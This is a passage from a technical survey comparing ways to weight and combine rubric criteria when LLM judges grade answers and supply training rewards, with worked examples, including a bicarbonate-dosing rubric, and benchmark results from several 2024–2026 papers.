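Shen and colleagues tested three sets of weights on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is objectively better. With rubrics written by the same method, GPT-4o as judge picked the better answer 70.0% of the time using equal weights, 72.4% using weights from a language model and 73.3% using whitened weights. The last two differ by about three pairs. When the rubric-writing process ran longer, accuracy fell to 66.3% with equal weights but barely changed with whitened weights, at 73.1%, as one would expect if the additional criteria mostly repeated earlier ones. The criteria mattered far more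 than the weights, since accuracy was only 42.9% with rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any sample answers.

### Fitting weights to human ratings

If people have rated answers both overall and on each criterion, an evaluator can work out which combination of criteria best predicts the overall rating. Rao and Callison-Burch recovered the weights behind chemistry marks this way. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Twenty-four trained judges supplied 741 sets of ratings, each covering eight criteria and overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same nine questions, and a small neural network learned to predict each judge's overall rating from those answers.

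Unlike a weighted sum, the network can combine the scores nonlinearly, and some of its parameters are specific to each judge. On 223 conversations with real users, its typical error was 0.42 points, compared with 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's own satisfaction rating and 0.82 for always guessing the average. Yet its predictions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.35. If the error and the correlation describe the same pooled ratings, an error about half that of a constant guess should imply a correlation above 0.8. Perhaps the network learned more about how generous each judge was than about which conversations that judge preferred, and the correlation reflects only the preferences.

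Removing the judge-specific parameters raised the error to 0.60 and lowered the correlation to 0.20. The judges evidently differed in how they turned criteria into an overall rating, or at least in how they used the scale, so a single set of weights would have fitted many of them poorly.

A criterion's fitted importance also depends on how well the judge measures it. When Hashemi and colleagues left out the question on whether the assistant cited sources, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.08, but leaving out redundancy made almost no difference. People may still care about redundancy, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for it had a correlation of only 0.03 with human scores, so the network had little to learn from.

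Some published weights come from tuning on a benchmark instead. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, which scores answers to help train other models. It rates five attributes from 0 to 4, and they combined three of them as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a test of reward models, so a high score on RewardBench isn't independent evidence for those weights.

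In the human ratings that Wang and colleagues collected, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.94, so replacing their weights of 0.65 and 0.8 with equal weights would hardly change the ranking of answers. The recommended weights for a larger reward model trained on the same data were quite different, at 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. Neither set should be read as a measure of what people value.

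### Weighting by confidence in each verdict

A criterion can be important and still be hard to judge. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give less weight to verdicts that the judge seems unsure about. They ask the judge about each yes/no criterion in six wordings with the same meaning and take the majority verdict. They measure the judge's uncertainty by the share of replies that disagree with the majority.

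To turn that share into a weight, they use conformal calibration, a statistical method that compares a new case with past cases whose correct answers are known. Their past cases are about 2,000 verdicts with correct labels. For each one, they compute the gap between the average of the six replies (counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0) and the correct label. The weight of a new verdict, before rescaling the weights to sum to 1, is

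(1 + number of past gaps at least as large as the new one) / (1 + number of past verdicts)

where the new gap is the share of replies that disagree with the majority. A unanimous verdict has a gap of 0 and always gets a weight of 1. If the replies split five to one, the gap is 0.17. If 299 of 1,999 past gaps were at least that large, the weight would be 300/2,000, or 0.15.

These weights apply to individual verdicts, so two answers to the same question can have different weights on the same criterion. Suppose an answer satisfies four criteria unanimously and fails a fifth by five replies to one. With equal weights it scores 0.80, but with the weights above it scores 4/4.15, or 0.96. The doubtful failure barely lowers the score, even if it concerns the most important criterion in the rubric.

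Pan and colleagues prove that a verdict has at most an α chance of being both correct and given a weight of α or less. The proof assumes that past and new verdicts are statistically interchangeable, which is only approximately true when they come from different question sets. The bound also doesn't protect against a judge that is consistently wrong, because six identical mistakes receive full weight.

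Across three judges and five benchmarks, the method beat equal weights by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points, with a median of 4.2. Some of that gain came from asking the judge six times and taking the majority verdict. In the case with the largest gain, Pan and colleagues raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2% by using majority verdicts with equal weights, and to 75.9% by adding the confidence weights. The criteria again mattered more than the weights. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge on the RubricBench benchmark, replacing human-written rubrics with rubrics from a language model cut accuracy with equal weights from 78.0% to 50.1%, and confidence weights raised it only to 51.5%.

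### Comparing criteria in pairs

Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, replaces the single request for all the weights with many small questions. It adapts a method that Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s for group and business decisions.

For each pair of criteria, the method gives a language model the user's question, the full rubric and the two criteria, and asks which criterion should carry more weight. The model can also answer that neither should. The instructions define importance as the credit an answer should lose for failing the criterion, so for yes/no items the model is in effect comparing swings from fail to pass. Because models can favour an option for its position, the method asks about each pair twice, in both orders, and a criterion wins only if both replies choose it.

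The results go into a table called a comparison matrix. Each entry is a fixed number α if the row's criterion beat the column's, 1/α if it lost, and 1 otherwise. Suppose α is 3, accuracy beats both completeness and clarity, and those two tie.

| | Accuracy | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Completeness | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

If the comparisons are all consistent with one another, each entry equals the ratio of two weights, as it does here with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The method finds the weights by computing the matrix's principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. In the first row, 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is 3 times 0.6. Each of the other rows gives 0.6, which is 3 times 0.2. The common multiplier, λ, equals the number of criteria, K, when the comparisons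 are consistent and is larger when they are not.

Now suppose that completeness is also judged 3 times as important as clarity. Accuracy should then have 3 times the weight of completeness and 9 times the weight of clarity, but the direct comparison between accuracy and clarity still gives 3. No weights satisfy all three comparisons, and the eigenvector gives a compromise of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, with λ = 3.136. The misfit, (λ − K)/(K − 1), is 0.068 here. Dividing it by the average misfit for random matrices of the same size, about 0.58 for three criteria, gives a consistency ratio of 0.12.

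Saaty's customary limit for the consistency ratio is 0.10, so this matrix would fail even though the model ranked the criteria in a sensible order. It would fail only because every win counts as 3. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and prove that the weights still follow the model's order whenever its judgements don't contradict each other. If clarity instead beat accuracy, the three criteria would form a circle, the ratio would rise to 1.15, and all three weights would be equal.

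When the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the model reads its earlier judgements and reasons, then judges every pair again. The method keeps the new matrix only if it is more consistent. Yang and colleagues allowed one such round.

The model's output indicates which criterion matters more but not by how much, so α has to set the size of the difference. In the example with a clear order, changing α from 3 to 2 lowers the weight of accuracy from 0.58 to 0.49. A fixed α also limits how far one criterion can dominate a long rubric. If one essential item ranks above ten minor items that are tied with each other, and α is 3, the essential item has a weight of 3/13, and any four of the minor items together outweigh it.

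A rubric with 11 criteria takes 110 requests, or 220 with a revision. In the experiments, the input to GPT-4.1 totaled about 40,000 to 186,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per question. The resulting weights apply to every answer to that question, so the computation is easier to justify when there are many answers to compare.

### How much accuracy improves

Yang and colleagues compared weighting methods on six benchmarks. Each example has a question, two answers and a label for the better one. A method gets full credit if it gives the better answer the higher total, and half credit for a tie. GPT-4.1 supplied the weights, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged the answers on every criterion. All methods used the same rubrics and verdicts, so only the weights differed.

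| Benchmark | Equal weights | Direct request | Importance labels | Whitened weights | Pairwise comparisons | Gain over equal weights (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.795 | 2.4 |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.612 | 2.9 |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.783 | 2.1 |
| RM-Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 2.9 |
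| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 1.3 |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.762 | 4.2 |

The pairwise-comparison method scored highest on all six benchmarks. The paper's headline improvement of 5.79% is a relative gain on Precise-IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions. Accuracy there rose from 72.0% to 76.2%, or 4.2 percentage points. Across the benchmarks, the average gain over equal weights was 2.6 points, and the average lead over the best competing method on each benchmark was only 0.7 points.

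Some of these differences rest on very few examples. Pan and colleagues report 480 pairs in Precise-IF, 1,147 in RubricBench and 169 in ResearchQA, so the gains amount to about 20 pairs on Precise-IF and 28 on RubricBench, but only five on ResearchQA.

Asking directly for weights improved on equal weights by an average of 0.2 points and did worse on two benchmarks. Averaging the weights from several requests, or asking for importance labels, worked better. Labels brought gains of up to 2.6 points, whereas removing them made no measurable difference in the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, but there the judge gave one overall score instead of adding weighted verdicts. Splitting the task into separate questions also seems to help. When Yang and colleagues had the model compare all the pairs in one reply, JudgeBench accuracy fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights.

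They chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which gives their method an advantage over equal weights, which have nothing to tune. If they chose these values on the same pairs they used to report results, the reported gains are somewhat too high. But tuning α is unlikely to explain all the improvement, because every value they tried from 2 up beat whitened weights on average across four benchmarks.

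The gains also held up with different judges. Across five judges and six benchmarks, pairwise weights beat equal weights in 29 of 30 combinations, by up to 4.6 points, and lost by 0.3 points in the other. But the choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of weights. On JudgeBench, equal weights reached 58.9% with GPT-4.1 mini as judge and 80.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Training on the weighted total

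Yang and colleagues also used the totals as rewards to train three small Qwen models on questions from real chatbot users. The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that beat reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, after an adjustment for length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Averaged direct requests | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
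| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.1 | 46.4 |

For the smallest model, the paper reports a relative improvement of 40.87%, or 6.8 points, over the untrained model. Training on equal weights is a fairer baseline, and the gains over it are 4.5, 3.8 and 2.7 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, the style-adjusted gains over equal weights are 2.9, 1.2 and 1.0 points. GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the finished models, so part of the improvement may reflect its own biases.

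Confidence weights produced larger differences. Pan and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions that need no rubric to mark. Qwen3 8B scored 55.1% after training with equal weights and 65.7% with confidence weights, and GLM-4 9B scored 33.3% and 50.0%. Their main comparison leaves out the untrained models, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from confidence weights improving the models and how much from equal weights making them worse. In another experiment, reweighting the criteria did not repair a trained model, so better weights don't solve every problem in training either.

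## The case for rules that do not simply add

Suppose a doctor asks a chatbot how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man over the next four hours. The man has severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula puts his full requirement at 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the problem too fast is risky, so a good answer recommends about 150 mEq to begin with. Gunjal and colleagues print their rubric for this question, which has six positive items:

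- applying the right formula (5 points)
- recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours (5)
- explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first (4)
- showing the steps of the calculation (3)
- using the patient's weight and blood values accurately (3)
- interpreting the base deficit, a measure of the excess acid (2)

A seventh item deducts a point for ignoring the risks of overcorrection. Ignoring that item, an answer that does everything except recommend the safe dose scores 17/22, or 0.77. A shorter answer that gives the formula, the safe dose and the reason for partial correction scores 14/22, or 0.64. The higher-scoring answer gives the doctor a figure of 780 mEq and a warning not to administer it all at once, but no recommended dose.

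The problem does not depend on the exact weights. The two answers score 0.77 and 0.61 with the weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 that Gunjal and colleagues used in training. Critics of the weighted sum object to letting some criteria make up for others. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains, an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones.

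### Diminishing returns and dependence

One way a weighted sum of raw scores can misrepresent what an evaluator values is that it does not account for diminishing returns within a criterion. The evaluator can fix this, as in Debreu's sum, by transforming that criterion's score before adding. If the transformation is a square root, a rise from 0 to 0.25 is worth 0.5, and a rise from 0.75 to 1 is worth only 0.13.

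A sum also can't make the value of one criterion depend on another. An evaluator might want the explanation of partial correction to count only if the answer gives a safe dose, because the doctor can't act on the explanation alone. This breaks preferential independence, the condition that lets a sum match someone's preferences. Transforming the explanation's score changes how much it adds, but that amount still doesn't depend on the dose.

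*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a transformation that accounts for diminishing returns when combining reward models for different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each model scores answers on a log-odds scale, so the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that people would prefer one to the other. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each of two properties, while another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. The log-odds are 2.2 and 2.2 for the first answer and −0.2 and 4.6 for the second. Both pairs add up to 4.4, so a simple sum gives the same score to an answer that is good on both properties and one that is strong on only one.

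Their remedy is to replace each reward with

u = log σ(r − r₀)

where r₀ is the reference answer's reward and σ turns log-odds into a probability. Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second. The transformation also flattens gains near the top. With raw rewards, and the penalty for drifting from the original model set to 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the trained model about ten times as likely to write it. With transformed rewards, the factor is 1.01. When Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed sum did better than the raw one at every penalty strength they tried.

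The paper interprets the transformed sum as a logical AND, because it tracks the probability that an answer is good on every property. That holds only if the judgements on different properties are independent once the answer is fixed. If an answer has a 50% chance of being good on each of two properties, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%. The separate rewards contain no information about how the judgements are related, as the paper acknowledges, so its method has to assume independence.

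### Five other rules on the same answers

The simplest alternative to adding is to take the **minimum**, so that an answer's overall score is its lowest individual score. The **product** multiplies the scores, and the **geometric mean** takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of criteria. A **gate** gives zero to answers that fail some condition and applies another rule to the rest. In the table below, the condition is an accuracy of at least 0.5, and answers that meet it get the plain average.

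Another approach measures **distance to an ideal**. Let D⁺ be an answer's straight-line distance from a perfect set of scores, and D⁻ its distance from the worst possible set. The total is then

D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

which is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for the worst one. For an answer with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, D⁺ is √(0.1² + 0.4² + 0.5²), or 0.648, and D⁻ is √(0.9² + 0.6² + 0.5²), or 1.192, so the total is 0.648.

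P and Q are the two answers from the first worked example. P is correct but sketchy, and Q is thorough and readable but wrong in important places. R is mediocre in every respect, and T is complete, clear and entirely wrong.

| Answer | Accuracy, completeness, clarity | Average | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean | Gate | Distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.270 | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.648 |
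| Q | 0.4, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.750 | 0.400 | 0.342 | 0.699 | 0 | 0.692 |
| R | 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.275 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| T | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.586 |

The average can't separate P from T. The minimum can, but it puts R first and ignores everything except the lowest score, so P would gain nothing from becoming perfectly accurate. (Giving each criterion's shortfall from the ideal its own weight, and judging an answer by the largest, turns the minimum into the weighted Chebyshev rule.)

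The product puts T last but still ranks Q above P. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so when no score is zero, multiplying scores ranks answers exactly as adding their logarithms does. A product therefore expresses diminishing returns, but it makes one criterion's value depend on another only when a score is zero. The distance rule protects even less against a decisive failure, since T still scores 0.586. It penalises uneven scores through D⁺ but rewards them through D⁻. Of the five rules, only the gate both puts P first and excludes Q, because the evaluator has specified that other scores can't make up for poor accuracy.

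*FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules on replies to people in distress. It scores how well the model reads the image, the person's emotion and the situation, then its choice of support strategy and its final reply. The paper's own rule averages the first three scores and multiplies the result by the other two. The total never exceeds the reply's score, so a bad reply gets a low total however high the first three scores are.

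The researchers scored the same 1,829 answers with each rule and kept the 457 that scored highest under that rule. They counted an answer as a critical failure if either its strategy or its reply scored in the bottom quarter of all the answers.

| Rule | Average strategy score | Average reply score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.325 | 0.328 | 2.4% |
| Geometric mean | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0% |
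| Minimum | 0.314 | 0.311 | 0% |
| Average of three, times the other two | 0.343 | 0.346 | 0% |

The plain average kept 11 answers with critical failures. The geometric mean and the minimum removed them, but the answers they kept had slightly worse strategies and replies on average than those the sum kept. These two rules protect every criterion equally, even the less important ones. The mixed rule did best on both measures, partly because it multiplies by the same scores the table uses to compare the rules.

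Another of their results is a clearer argument against adding the scores. In 65% of the answers, the model understood the person fairly well but chose a very weak strategy or wrote a very weak reply. The plain average still gave these answers 103% of the mean reward, while the mixed rule gave them 28%.

### Switches and gates in training

Gates predate rubric-based training. In 2023 Meta trained its Llama 2 chatbots with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and combined them with a switch instead of a sum. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the reward was the safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it was the helpfulness score.

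This prevents helpfulness from offsetting danger, but it has drawbacks. On a tagged prompt, helpfulness doesn't count, so a useful answer scores no higher than a bare refusal with the same safety score. The threshold also depends on an imperfect safety model. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers the model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe ones. If the prompt had no tag, the other 45% would have received their helpfulness scores.

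Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a gate to rubrics for questions about images. They divide each rubric's criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or if it scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more of them. It is also zero if the answer repeats endlessly or mixes languages. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum. If the formula and the safe dose were the essential criteria in the bicarbonate rubric, the answer without a dose would score 0 and the short answer would still score 0.64.

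The gate can be harsher than it looks because it uses rescaled scores. For each criterion, Yu and colleagues spread out the scores of all answers to the same question to magnify small differences. If every answer passes a set threshold and the scores differ, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. As the formulas stand, an answer that falls slightly short of the best one on two essential criteria has two partial scores, so its reward is zero even if both original scores were 0.95.

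Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, on three sets of questions. Its average scores over 15 benchmarks were 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for models they trained with only a check of the final answer. These gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points reflect the whole package, including the rubrics, the programs that check some of the criteria, the rescaling and the gate. Because the baseline had no rubric, the comparison doesn't show whether a gate works better than a plain sum of the same criteria.

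### Credit that depends on other criteria

A gate applies to the whole answer, but often the dependence is only between particular criteria. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a penalty for leaving out a disclaimer about medical uncertainty, which makes sense only if the answer gives clinical advice. Credit for using evidence should likewise shrink if the facts are wrong. The paper's method, GEAR, uses a graph of these dependencies to adjust each criterion's score before adding the scores together.

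A language model draws up the graph once for each rubric, linking a criterion to others that it depends on. Each link has a retention factor, λ, which is the share of the criterion's credit that survives if the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. The judge then scores each criterion separately. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, its adjusted score is

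qᵢ = pᵢ × (qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ)

where qⱼ is the adjusted score of the criterion it depends on. If there are several such criteria, the formula has one bracket for each. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with q in place of p.

Suppose the safe dose is a strong prerequisite for explaining partial correction. In the answer without a dose, the explanation then gets 0.8 points instead of 4, and the total falls from 17 to 13.8 out of 22, or 0.63. The short answer still scores 0.64, so this one link reverses the order. If the judge is unsure about the dose and scores it 0.7, the explanation keeps 76% of its points, whereas a hard gate would require the dose to be counted as either present or absent.

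Lv and colleagues trained two models with a plain sum, with GEAR, and with a hard version of GEAR that uses the same graph but cancels credit completely when a condition fails. The scores below are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three training runs for each method.

| Model | Plain sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

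Hard gates did worse than the plain sum on every benchmark with both models. Lv and colleagues attribute this to noisy verdicts cancelling credit that the answers deserved. On 300 human-labelled cases, hard gates preserved only 23% of the credit whose conditions were met, while GEAR preserved 65%. GEAR also cut undeserved credit and penalties from 0.082 to 0.010, on a scale where 1 equals all the positive points in a rubric.

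The links have to be sensible. When Lv and colleagues rewired the graph at random, the Qwen model's score on a 500-question version of HealthBench fell from GEAR's 62.9 to 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7. Human checkers judged 92% of 180 sampled links valid, but this check doesn't show how many links the graphs were missing.

Models trained with GEAR averaged 61.5 on HealthBench's official score, which is itself a weighted sum, while models trained with the plain sum averaged 55.2. A weighted sum may therefore be a reasonable way to report quality without being the best reward for improving it.

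### Distance from the best and worst answers

*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns distance to an ideal into a reward. During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and a judge compares every pair on each criterion. An answer's score on a criterion is the share of its comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. The method puts the criteria on a common scale and gives more weight to those that are important, separate the eight answers and don't overlap with others. It then builds an ideal profile from the eight answers' best score on each criterion, and a negative ideal from their worst. The reward is D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻), as before, plus a fixed bonus for following the required format.

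The choice of rule can change which answer wins. In one group of eight answers, with the same scores and weights, the weighted sum gave one answer 0.670 and another 0.623, while the distance rule gave the first 0.607 and the second 0.669.

After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks of open-ended questions, compared with 59.83 after training with a weighted sum of the same win rates and weights. When Shen, Liu and colleagues kept the distance rule but fixed the ideals, with zero as the worst and the maximum possible score as the best, the average was 60.81. Measuring distance instead of adding therefore accounts for about 1 point of the gain, and taking the ideals from the group accounts for the other 2.2. The same model judged the answers in training and on the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect its biases as a judge.

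Pairwise comparison mattered more than either. When the judge scored each answer separately, the same method averaged only 57.86. Comparing pairs on one criterion at a time took 2 billion tokens of judging over the whole run, compared with 0.07 billion for a baseline that scored each answer once.

Because the ideals come from the group, an answer's rank can also depend on which other answers are in it. When the distance rule is applied directly to the scores of P, Q and R, the ideal is 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 and the negative ideal is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Q scores 0.52 and P scores 0.48. Adding T, the entirely wrong answer, lowers the worst accuracy to zero and raises the best completeness and clarity to 1. P now scores 0.58 and Q scores 0.57, so P overtakes Q even though neither answer has changed. An evaluator who wants to know which of two answers is better may find that hard to accept.

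### Replies in defence of the sum

A gate makes the whole total depend on a few verdicts, so it magnifies the judge's mistakes. The judge that Yu and colleagues trained assessed 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, even though their rubrics have about three criteria each. If a judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing each satisfied item, 19% of perfect answers score zero under a gate on four essential items. In a sum, the same mistakes lower a perfect answer's score by 5% on average.

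The ties that yes/no scores create can also make rankings less accurate. Fan and colleagues had a judge score groups of answers, and counted a group as correctly ranked only if every answer that truly satisfied more criteria had a strictly higher total than those that satisfied fewer. On one dataset, adding the raw scores ranked 75.30% of groups correctly. Converting each score to a yes or no before adding reduced this to 31.41%, while converting each score to a probability left it almost unchanged at 74.58%.

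A gate adds ties, because every answer that fails it scores zero. This matters when a model learns from differences between the scores of its answers to the same question. If the model satisfies an essential criterion one time in ten and writes eight answers, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail and the model learns nothing from that question. A sum would still give the better failing answers higher scores, although that could also teach the model to polish wrong answers.

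Products have a different weakness in that they depend on where the scale starts. Suppose one answer scores 1 and 5 on two criteria, and another scores 2 and 2. On a scale from 1 to 5, the products are 5 and 4, so the first answer wins. If the evaluator relabels the same levels 0 to 4, the products are 0 and 1, and the second answer wins. A sum prefers the first answer either way, because relabelling takes the same amount off both totals. This problem arises in *Grounding the Score* (2026), which rates the steps in a model's reasoning about images and has to shift the step scores to make them positive before taking their geometric mean. In a product, zero should mean a failure that nothing can offset, but few rating scales define their lowest level that strictly.

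Defenders of the sum can also imitate some gates with a very large weight. The other positive items in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 17 points, so after allowing for the penalty item, a weight of 19 on the safe dose ranks every answer that includes it above every answer that doesn't. The remaining items still rank the answers that lack it, so they don't all tie. For picking the best of several answers, such a weight works as well as the gate.

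A large weight imitates a gate less well when the size of the score matters. With a weight of 18, the answer that lacks only the dose still scores 17/35, or 0.49. If the formula and the dose are both essential, each needs more than 12 points to outweigh the four other items. But however far the two weights are raised together, an answer that lacks only the dose still scores over half, whereas a gate would give it zero. Judging errors also remain a problem with a large weight, since a wrong verdict on the dose changes the score by 0.51 when the dose is worth 18 points, compared with 0.23 when it is worth 5.

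A weighted sum is even harder to use in place of a gate when scores are graded. A gate that requires an accuracy of 0.5 treats outputs scoring 0.89 and 0.90 as equally acceptable and ranks them on the other criteria. In a weighted sum, an accuracy weight large enough to stop those criteria from offsetting a failure would also make the 0.01 difference outweigh most of what they could contribute to the score.

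A large weight can't express a prerequisite either, because the explanation of partial correction earns its 4 points with or without the dose. But an evaluator can often keep using a sum by rewriting the criteria. One way is conjunctive grouping, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes as combining several criteria that must all hold into a single item. If the formula and the safe dose become one item worth 10 points, the answer without a dose falls to 12/22, or 0.55, below the short answer's 0.64.

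Lv and colleagues also tried keeping the plain sum and writing each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that depends on it. Averaged over both models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewriting the criteria alone therefore gave a little over half of GEAR's improvement.

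## The case for one overall judgement, or for no total at all

A gate or a dependency graph works only if someone has foreseen how the criteria depend on each other. An evaluator can skip that step by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, as opposed to explicit aggregation, in which the judge scores each criterion separately and a formula combines the scores. Other critics of the formula would publish the criterion scores side by side, without a total, and let each user decide which ones matter.

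### Letting the judge combine the criteria

In the bicarbonate example, a weighted sum ranked an answer with no recommended dose above a shorter one that gave the safe dose. A judge that reads the whole rubric can reverse that order without a gate, because the first answer gives the doctor nothing to act on. It can also reward a confident tone in a correct answer and penalize it in a wrong one. If three rubric items repeat the same fact, the judge can count it once. It can also mark down an answer for a dangerous recommendation that the rubric's author never thought of.

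In principle, the trade-off between two criteria can vary with the question, the answer and the other criteria, so the judge's preferences need not satisfy the independence condition behind a weighted sum. Implicit aggregation also avoids the need to choose weights and takes fewer requests. The medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues wrote have 7.5 items on average, so scoring 16 answers to a question takes about 120 requests if the judge assesses one item at a time, and 16 if it gives one score per answer.

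Gunjal and colleagues tested both kinds of aggregation as training rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For explicit aggregation, they used the weights described earlier. For implicit aggregation, they gave the judge the same criteria, with importance labels instead of numbers, and had it rate each answer from 1 to 10. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond.

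Implicit aggregation did best overall. In relative terms, it beat a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Those two figures mostly measure the value of having a rubric. The same is true of a second experiment, which used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing. The model scored 23.9% after training with rubric-free ratings, 31.7% when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% with implicit aggregation.

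The comparison between explicit and implicit aggregation is less decisive. Explicit aggregation did worse with one set of hand-picked weights. Gunjal and colleagues consider such weights hard to tune but easier to interpret, and leave the choice to practitioners. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a clinical training run in which explicit aggregation scored higher on HealthBench Professional (68.30 to 64.07), but implicit aggregation scored higher once the scores were adjusted for length (53.45 to 44.57).

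*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a single verdict wastes information. Suppose a judge compares two answers that differ by Δ in originality, and originality makes up a share α of the overall verdict. The verdict then depends on αΔ plus the differences on every other criterion, and the statistical information it gives about Δ is proportional to α². With K equally important criteria, α is 1/K, so this information is of the order of 1/K². With ten criteria, roughly a hundred overall verdicts would give as much information about originality as one verdict on originality alone.

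Separate criterion scores matter to a developer who wants to know which criterion an answer failed, but they matter less for the total. If judging errors are independent and equally large, the average of ten overall scores is as precise as the average of ten separate criterion scores, and both take ten requests. In practice, evaluators usually ask for the overall score only once, which saves nine requests but makes the reward noisier.

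### How accurately each method grades

Training results mix the quality of the grades with everything else that happens in training. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, looked at the grades themselves. They compared five ways of using a rubric, with GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, smaller versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku as judges. Experts had already graded all the responses:

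- 235 school essays from a collection called PERSUADE
- 596 replies to harmful requests from HarmBench
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions (BioTAQ)
- 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA online (TwistDNA)

In the simplest method, "single rubric", the judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one score. Two others score the parts separately. In "criteria decomposition", a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria. In "list of items", the judge marks each item as met or unmet and the program adds up the marks. The table gives the average distance from the experts' score as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

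| Test | How the parts were scored | GPT-4.1, one score | GPT-4.1, parts | Mean of five judges, one score | Mean of five judges, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Subcriteria | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.156 |
| Harmful requests | Subcriteria | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.119 | 0.257 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.168 | 0.146 |
| DNA orders | List of items | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.058 | 0.092 |

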